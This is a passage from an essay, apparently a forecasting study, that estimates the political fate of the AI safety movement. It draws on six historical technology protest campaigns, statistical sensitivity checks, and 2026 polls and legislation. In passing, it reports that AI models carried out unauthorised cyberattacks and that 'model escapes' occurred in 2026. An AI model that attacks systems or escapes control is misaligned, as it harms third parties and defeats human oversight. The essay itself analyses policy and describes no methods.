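The exact ratings have little effect on the weighted shares. Changing any one rating by two points moves no outcome's share by more than six percentage points. Giving all six cases the same rating produces shares of 33%, 50% and 17%. Squaring the ratings, so that close analogues count for much more, produces 33%, 59% and 9%.

The highest-rated-analogue rule is more fragile. If European crops had a rating of 8 instead of 6, it would give durable policy.

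Bias is a bigger problem than random error, because biased errors don't cancel out. Suppose a hopeful rater adds two points to each of the two cases that ended in durable policy and takes two points off each of the three that faded. The shares become 48% for durable policy, 39% for fading and 13% for splitting. Anyone who knows how the campaigns ended could do this without noticing.

*On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2009) suggests getting the ratings from data instead of opinion. To estimate the risk of an operation, a statistician would give each characteristic of past patients, such as age or blood pressure, a weight in the measure of similarity. The statistician would then predict each past patient's result from the others' and keep the weights that produce the smallest total squared error. This could work with hundreds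 of patients but not with six campaigns, because Harrison's framework alone has more questions than there are cases, and some set of weights would fit almost any result.

A cruder test gives all the cases equal ratings and predicts each of the six campaigns from the other five. Its average Brier score is 0.88, worse than the 0.67 from assigning each outcome a probability of one third. The test is harsh, because removing a case also removes some of the support for its outcome, but it gives no sign that the outcomes of these campaigns help predict one another.

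### The United States, Europe and the longer horizon

The American and European questions about AI are separate, but the forecast of 33%, 55% and 12% combines evidence from both. American cases account for 23 of the 33 rating points, or 70%. The table gives a separate forecast for each place, at ten years and at thirty. The two crop campaigns are less than thirty years past their peaks, so their codes in the last column are the latest available.

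| Cases | Outcome | Ten years | Thirty years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six | Durable policy | 33% | 30% |
| | Fading | 55% | 55% |
| | Splitting | 12% | 15% |
| Four American | Durable policy | 22% | 0% |
| | Fading | 78% | 78% |
| | Splitting | 0% | 22% |
| Two European | Durable policy | 60% | 100% |
| | Fading | 0% | 0% |
| | Splitting | 40% | 0% |

Changing the horizon barely changes the combined figures, because the two cases that swap outcomes have almost the same rating. American environmentalism goes from durable policy to splitting, and West German nuclear power does the reverse. The forecast for each place changes a great deal, so a forecaster who looked only at the combined figures would wrongly conclude that the horizon hardly matters.

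The 0% for durable policy in the United States at thirty years also depends on the assumption that environmentalists' main demand had become limits on greenhouse gases. Without that assumption, the figure stays at 22%.

Separate forecasts for the United States and Europe make more sense than a combined one, because political institutions had a large effect on the outcomes, most obviously in the two crop campaigns. But two European cases are far too few to justify a forecast of 0% or 100%. With one imaginary case added for each outcome, following Laplace, and all cases rated equally, the ten-year forecast for the United States is 29% durable policy, 57% fading and 14% splitting. For Europe it is 40% durable policy, 20% fading and 40% splitting, but three of the five cases behind those figures are imaginary.

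A weighted average also can't project a trend forward. Gilboa and colleagues describe a series in which an event's frequency rises from 10% to 20%, 30% and 40%. Most people would expect about 50% next, but no weighted average of those figures can exceed 40%. The American campaign that peaked in 1970 won durable policy, but those that peaked in 1977, 1982 and 2000 faded. Four cases can't establish a trend, but if Congress has become less willing to pass this kind of law, 22% is too high. Growing division between the parties would also make splitting more likely than these ten-year codes suggest.

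### How little six cases can show

Even with a perfect procedure, six campaigns are too few to estimate the rates precisely. Three of the six faded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 88% for the underlying rate. If researchers kept drawing six campaigns at random and calculating an interval this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval is 4% to 78% for durable policy, which had two cases, and less than 1% to 64% for splitting, which had one.

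These intervals assume that the cases are a random sample from a complete list of campaigns. But the cases are campaigns that people interested in AI already talk about, and no confidence interval accounts for that selection.

More cases would narrow the interval, but slowly. If half of thirty campaigns faded, the interval would be 31% to 69%, and if half of a hundred did, it would be 40% to 60%. In Gamson's random sample of 53 American groups, 26 won new advantages, which gives an interval of roughly 35% to 63%.

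Social scientists have studied many more than six movements, but they choose which ones to study. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 45 articles from leading sociology journals, containing 54 analyses of a movement's political influence. The influence was strong in 18 analyses, moderate in 20, weak in 12, absent in three and negative in one. It was at least moderate in 70% of them, which sounds encouraging for AI campaigners.

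However, most of the 54 analyses cover a few of the largest American movements. Only three of the 24 analyses of labour, Black civil rights and feminism (12.5%) found weak influence or none. Of the other 30, 13 (43%) found weak, no or negative influence. Three of the six environmental analyses found only weak influence, and both analyses of anti-war movements found weak influence at most.

Influence is also easier to achieve than durable policy, and 40 of the 54 analyses looked at a single policy. Amenta and colleagues add that movements have particular trouble with issues that involve large amounts of money or power, military matters, or the main divisions in national politics. AI already involves the first two, so 70% is probably too optimistic a base rate for AI safety, even before adjusting for the stricter definition of success.

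Other large classes produce other numbers, such as the global warming study's 92% rate of government intervention among alarms that politicians had already endorsed.

### Campaigns that learned from each other

Confidence intervals also assume that the cases are independent, but these aren't. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1888. If two societies have the same custom because one copied the other, they don't count as two independent pieces of evidence about what causes the custom.

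The nuclear cases are connected through New England. The Clamshell Alliance, which tried to stop a reactor at Seabrook, New Hampshire, took the idea of non-violent site occupation from the West German village of Wyhl. According to Clamshell Alliance's *Clam International* (2024), two activists from western Massachusetts had visited Wyhl and told people at home about it. Police arrested 18 people at Seabrook on 1 August 1976, 180 three weeks later, and more than 1,400 the following May. The online newspaper Narco News credits these protests with inspiring a national movement against both nuclear power and the arms race. The freeze first went on the ballot in 1980, also in western Massachusetts, though that doesn't prove the same people were behind it.

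The genetics cases have even closer ties. Schurman and Munro interviewed early opponents of genetic engineering and found that many had come from other campaigns. Jonathan King and Philip Bereano had belonged to Science for the People, the group that warned Cambridge about Harvard's laboratory. Marty Teitel helped finance the opposition through a foundation that also took up nuclear power. Terri Goldberg, who ran the Council for Responsible Genetics, recalled that activists regretted not having questioned nuclear power and industrial chemicals sooner, and wanted to act early this time.

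Ideas also crossed the Atlantic before the European protests of the 1990s. The British scholars Peter Wheale and Ruth McNally spent a year in the United States collecting material for a book critical of genetic engineering, which they published in 1988. A 1987 workshop in Bogève, France, brought together nearly forty people from 22 countries to agree on a common position.

Campaigns that share people and ideas can still end in opposite ways, as the two crop campaigns did, but the overlap reduces how much we learn from each extra case. Nobody has measured the correlation between campaigns' outcomes. If it were 0.2 for every pair, six cases would provide about as much information as three independent ones (6 / (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 3).

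Another way to allow for dependence is to group the cases into three families and give each family equal weight. The nuclear technology family contains the freeze and West Germany, the genetics family contains recombinant DNA and both crop campaigns, and American environmentalism is on its own. Keeping the ratings within each family, the forecast is 45% for durable policy, 43% for fading and 12% for splitting. This changes the leading outcome, even though the cases, codes and ratings are the same. A weakness of this grouping is that environmentalism gets as much weight as the three genetics cases combined.

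The AI safety movement also draws on earlier movements. Irreplaceable cites the freeze as a model, and some of its founders came from climate activism. If the movement's organisers learn from the freeze's early decline, they may avoid repeating it. Companies can learn from past cases too, and AI developers may already be studying how the food industry got Congress to override Vermont's GMO labelling law.

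Gilboa and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with war in the Middle East. People learn from each war and change their goals, so it alters the chance of the next one as well as providing evidence about it. Gilboa and colleagues know of no satisfactory way to assign an objective probability in such a situation. The 55% forecast for fading is best understood as a summary of someone's judgements about six campaigns, not a measured frequency that other people have to accept.

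### A better exercise

Some choices deserve far more care than others because they change the forecast more. Accepting partial success in two cases changed the forecast for durable policy by 39 percentage points, and using European instead of American cases changed it by 38. Removing one case or shifting all the relevant ratings in one direction changed it by about 15 points, while changing a single rating by two points changed it by about four. The choice between combining rules mattered only in close cases, where it could decide the answer.

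A research team could test whether structured analogies do better with more cases and proper safeguards. It would nominate campaigns from both sides of the debate and from a random draw, as already described, and then proceed as follows:

1. **Register the plan.** Before collecting any ratings, the team publishes the outcome tests, the combining rule and every variation it will report. The main forecast uses weighted shares with one imaginary case for each outcome, and gives related campaigns a single combined weight. The highest-rated analogue provides a second forecast.
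2. **Fix each campaign's main demand.** A historian writes it down using only documents from before the campaign's peak. This prevents coders from choosing a demand that fits what happened later.
3. **Find enough cases.** The American forecast needs at least thirty campaigns. Amenta and colleagues had earlier identified 34 major families of American movements from a century of coverage in the *New York Times*. The team could draw campaigns about technology from that record instead of relying on memory. Europe needs its own list.
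4. **Recruit experts who disagree.** Four support the AI safety movement, four think it is mistaken and four are historians with no public position on AI. They rate the cases alone, from descriptions that stop at the peak. Green and Armstrong suggested that a Delphi round might improve similarity ratings, so the experts could then see one another's anonymous reasons and revise. The team publishes a separate forecast from each group of four, before and after the revision.
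5. **Code the outcomes blind.** Two other people code every case separately without seeing the ratings or knowing that the study is about AI. Editors remove names and disguise the technology where they can. The coders say which campaigns they recognised, and the team repeats the calculation without those cases. It also reports how often the two coders agreed before a third person settled their differences.
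6. **Test the method on the past.** The team hides the outcome of one family of campaigns at a time, forecasts it from the remaining families and records the Brier score.
7. **Score the forecast in 2036.** The team compares it with equal thirds and with predictions from experts who didn't use analogies.

Comparing the groups of experts reveals bias. If supporters of the movement put durable policy at 50% and critics put it at 20%, the average of 35% would hide the most important result, that the forecast depends on who did the rating. If the two groups differ by only a few points, readers have much less reason to suspect bias.

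Blind coding would be the hardest part, because coders would recognise the famous campaigns and the lesser-known ones often have sparse records. It would also be slow. If two coders each spent ten hours on each of thirty campaigns, the work would take 600 hours in total.

The team should test the method on past campaigns before publishing a forecast about AI. If the method's average score is no better than 0.67, the team should report that it failed and give no probabilities for the AI safety movement.

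## How AI differs from the past cases, and what current evidence adds

Even a study of thirty campaigns with blind coders would face the objection that no past technology is enough like AI. AI changes within months. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026), two years earlier people knew AI mainly for finding information and making images, while today's best models solve complicated problems on their own and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Over a billion people use AI. Investors have put record sums into it, the United States and China compete over its military uses, and some of the people building it say it could kill everyone.

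Each of the six past cases shares only one or two of these features, and the combination may matter more than any single feature. For example, a company that fears its own product might stop building it if it had no rivals. The ten-year horizon is also open to doubt, because before 2036 AI could change the economy, government and campaigning itself, or even cause human extinction if the worst warnings are right. American politics, by contrast, worked much the same way in 1992 as it had in 1982.

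### Which outcome each difference favours

Rapid change in AI makes public interest less likely to fade, because people in Downs's cycle lose interest partly out of boredom, and AI keeps producing news. After the model escapes of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said the issues had "moved from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks". But rapid change also makes it harder to keep rules useful. If a law covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and developers learn to get the same abilities with less, the law could miss most of the dangerous models within a few years. Europe's GM law avoided this problem because it covered a whole way of making plants.

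AI's popularity mainly makes a freeze harder to win. Shoppers had no reason to miss GM soya, but people who rely on AI at work would resist losing it, much as drivers resisted giving up their cars. Popularity is a much smaller obstacle to audits, because people could keep using AI.

Heavy investment in AI makes the movement more likely to fade, or makes a split more likely if the industry comes to rely on one party for protection. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the midterms, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story. Members of Congress who vote for strict limits may hear from people worried about their savings as well as from lobbyists.

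Rivalry with China makes a partisan split more likely if one party cares more about staying ahead. This is the least novel difference from past cases, since the nuclear freeze campaign also had to contend with a rival superpower, the nuclear-armed Soviet Union. Some politicians also see no conflict between competing and regulating. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) describes a Democratic senator who wants to race China while regulating the most capable models like nuclear weapons and airplanes.

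Warnings from the people who build AI make durable policy more likely, because opponents can't easily dismiss them as ignorant. The recombinant DNA case is a reason for caution, because the insiders' own precautions satisfied most people and Congress never passed a law.

These differences point towards different outcomes, so AI's novelty doesn't favour any one of them, but it is a good reason to be less confident in the analogies. One way to reflect that lower confidence is to average the baseline of 33% durable policy, 55% fading and 12% splitting with equal thirds, which gives 33%, 44% and 23%. Forecasters who reject every analogue usually have to start from an intuition that nobody else can check. The base rate is only a starting point, and forecasters should adjust it as evidence about AI itself comes in.

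### How to adjust the forecast

Using Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies each outcome's share by the chance of seeing the new evidence if that outcome is going to happen, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose that by the end of 2027 a Senate committee approves a bill for mandatory AI audits, with votes from both parties. The forecaster judges that this had a 60% chance of happening on the path to durable policy and a 20% chance on each of the other two.

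| Outcome | Starting share | Chance of the vote | Product | Share if the vote happens | Share if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Durable policy | 33% | 60% | 19.8% | 60% | 20% |
| Fading | 55% | 20% | 11.0% | 33% | 66% |
| Splitting | 12% | 20% | 2.4% | 7% | 14% |

If the vote happens, only the ratio between the chances matters, so 30% and 10% would give the same result. A deadline that passes without a vote (the last column) is also evidence, and the forecaster should then lower the share for durable policy.

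The ratio is hard to choose. Three to one may be too high for a committee vote, because the whole House passed the nuclear freeze resolution and the campaign still faded. With a ratio of 1.5, durable policy rises only to 42%. The result also depends on the starting shares. The American cases, with one imaginary case added for each outcome, gave durable policy 29% and the other two outcomes 57% and 14%. A ratio of three raises durable policy to 55% and lowers the others to 36% and 9%.

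Forecasters can also count the same news twice. If they treated the Democrats' victory in November and the party's plans for AI bills as two separate events, each three times as likely on the durable path as otherwise, the probability of durable policy would rise from 33% to 82%. But the plans matter largely because of the victory, so most of the second adjustment would be a mistake.

### Laws in force and laws proposed

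In Europe, the movement already has much of the law it wants. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate those models itself and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Based on the two European analogues, with the same imaginary cases added, the estimated chance of durable policy was 40%. That now looks too low, and a figure above 50% seems reasonable, because European campaigners only have to keep a law, which is usually easier than winning one. The main risk is weak enforcement, and by December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months.

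American states have acted too, but less forcefully. California's law on the most capable models took effect in January 2026. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't require an independent audit. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company the size of Anthropic. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025. State of AI's *Federal vs state AI regulation* contrasts California's law with Colorado's rules, which are about discrimination by algorithms and so don't meet the movement's main demand.

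President Trump wants to stop states from writing their own AI rules, and his executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those rules in court. Congress could settle the matter by overriding state laws itself, and both main drafts in 2026 proposed this. The first, by a Republican and a Democrat in the House, would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The second was much stronger on safety. Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while also overriding state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

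A weak law with an override would repeat what happened to Vermont's GM labels, and a coder would probably code the outcome as fading. The Senate draft could lead to durable policy if the final law included outside checks. But Congress was far from agreement in September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive, and Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms was essentially gone.

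The Democrats then won both chambers. Representative Lori Trahan, who had co-written the House draft, now plans a bill requiring independent experts to test leading models against safety standards. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, promised to protect consumers from the energy costs of data centres, which would do nothing about dangerous models. But safety has become an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen, asking for third-party evaluation, a select committee on AI, and consideration of a ban on AI systems that improve themselves (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen replied with a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation and a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

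This looks a little like Nixon and Muskie competing over clean air in 1970, except that the competitors this time belong to the same party. Hickenlooper argues in his letter that a committee would help make Democrats the party Americans trust on AI, a goal Republicans have little reason to support.

Democrats also need Republican votes. According to the letter, they could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules. If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of the House and 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year. An analyst at the investment firm Raymond James told Reuters that legislation was much more likely than people expected, because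 a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

The election therefore raised the chance that Congress passes an AI law more than it raised the chance that the law lasts. A law that Democrats passed alone in 2029 would still have to survive until September 2036, possibly under a Republican president.

### What voters said about AI

After the midterms, polls seemed to show both that AI had decided many votes and that it had decided almost none.

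| Poll (2026) | What people were asked | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NBC exit poll, November | How much AI and data centres mattered to their vote | 56% said a crucial or major factor |
| Cygnal, November | What drove their vote | 1% chose AI |
| NBC, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres |
| Registered voters, September | Which of 13 issues they care about | AI came last |

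Gage reports the 56% figure, and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports the 1% figure from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. The two are compatible because the questions differ. Voters can call many things a major factor but name only one issue as the one that drove their vote. Someone who votes on the cost of living and blames data centres for a higher electricity bill could truthfully give both answers. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) makes a similar point about the 3%, noting that rising electricity prices are voters' main worry about data centres.

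The September poll of 1,502 people is more striking because the group that paid for it would presumably have liked AI to rank higher. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that the client was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. The same respondents, both Democrats and Republicans, wanted the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future.

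In 1970, over half of Americans named pollution among their top three problems for the government. The wording is too different for an exact comparison, but AI's last place out of 13 suggests that the public is much less concerned about AI now than it was about pollution then.

Opinions about AI are nonetheless widespread. In October, 64% of Americans thought it was developing too fast, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026). Most voters also wanted new regulations and thought that Trump and Congress weren't taking the risks seriously enough (*Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, Political Wire, 2026). But when few people vote on a widely shared preference, politicians can pass a law or let a bill fail with little notice, so these polls fit a future in which the movement fades at least as well as one in which it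 wins durable policy.

Congressional hearings on AI will probably increase in 2027, because Democrats will control the committees and want AI executives to testify under oath. A busy spring of hearings would make the test for fading slightly easier to meet, because the test compares attention in 2036 with attention in the year from September 2026, and the hearings would raise that baseline.

### Extinction, data centres and jobs

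The exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, so it can't show how many people were thinking about human extinction. In a Politico poll from September, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were divided over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

The anger campaigners met was mostly about other things. Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, heard focus groups describe data centres as "soulless" buildings where nobody works. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in the same Newsweek discussion that young union members in Michigan feared for careers they had just begun. He said voters were angry that the world was moving faster and further out of their control.

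That mood could help safety campaigners, who also want to slow AI development. It could also produce laws that don't help them, such as electricity discounts, water limits or rules on AI-related layoffs. A country could pass many popular laws on data centres without meeting the test for durable policy. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought existing liability law could deal with some specific harms from AI but not with existential risk.

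### Signs of a party split

Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November, approving 27 measures that restricted or opposed them and rejecting 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, although they mostly voted Republican anyway.

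Places with strong local opposition were more likely to hold a vote, so the 40 out of 41 figure is weaker evidence about the whole country than it appears. The results still show that ordinary Republicans will vote against the AI industry when the question is about their own town.

Members of Congress are more divided on data centres than voters are. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes ratings of every member from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (strongly in favour). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy. Safety had not yet become a party issue in Congress, which is encouraging for an audit law.

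It may not stay that way. The Politico poll found Trump's voters especially keen to keep a lead over China. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In a poll that an environmental group commissioned, battleground voters preferred Democrats on the issue by 21 points (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026)). A friendly pollster may have exaggerated that lead, but parties rarely give up an advantage of that size.

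Campaign spending suggests the same thing. Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million as of 6 November, with $27.9 million from the industry's Tech Right and $44.4 million from the safety and populist factions. The Tech Right's main network lost all three competitive general-election races it entered and kept more than $20 million for later. The populists opposed ten candidates, nine of them Republicans, and all ten lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the same election, so many of those Republicans would probably have lost anyway.

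The results for the Public First network, which backs safety candidates in both parties, matter more for the chance of a split. All four Democrats whom Gage names won, but four of the five Republicans lost. Safety groups will therefore have few new Republican allies when they seek the four or more Senate votes they need. The 12% share for splitting, which came entirely from West Germany, is probably too low for the United States.

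### Other forecasts of AI policy

Forecasting platforms have asked several questions about American AI law, but none about whether a law would last.

| Platform | Event | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Congress substantively regulates AI before 2026 | 1% |
| Metaculus | Congress passes an AI regulation bill before 2026 | 5% |
| Manifold | A statute or executive order adds an AI safety requirement in 2026 | 26% |
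| Metaculus | A law, regulation or executive order mandates safety checks before 20 January 2029 | 35% |

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* records that the first event did not happen, as its forecasters expected. The second figure, from Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* (2024), reflects similar doubts. Neither is much evidence about 2036, because Congress could do nothing for one year and still act in the next nine.

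A "yes" outcome in Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* is much easier to achieve than durable policy. A single new reporting duty for one type of company could count, even if the next president cancelled it.

The 35% figure is the most useful for comparison. It comes from Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), which predates the model escapes, the resignations and the midterms, so a current figure might well be higher. The deadline is the last day of Trump's term, so the forecast is largely about what his administration would accept and excludes anything the next president might sign.

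Expert panels have contributed less. Metaculus' *AI risk and policy forecasts* describes a two-day workshop in 2023 at which professional forecasters and subject specialists assessed ways to reduce AI risk. American politics has changed so much since then that their views are mainly of historical interest.

Comparing the 35% with the analogy-based shares requires two more guesses. Suppose a safety mandate adopted by January 2029 has a 50% chance of being strict enough, and lasting long enough, to count as durable policy in 2036. Suppose also that if no mandate is adopted by then, there is a 20% chance that a later one will meet the same test. The chance of durable policy is then 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.2, or about 30%. That is close to the 29% from the American cases, but the agreement depends on the guesses. Guesses of 30% and 10% give 17%, and guesses of 70% and 35% give 47%.
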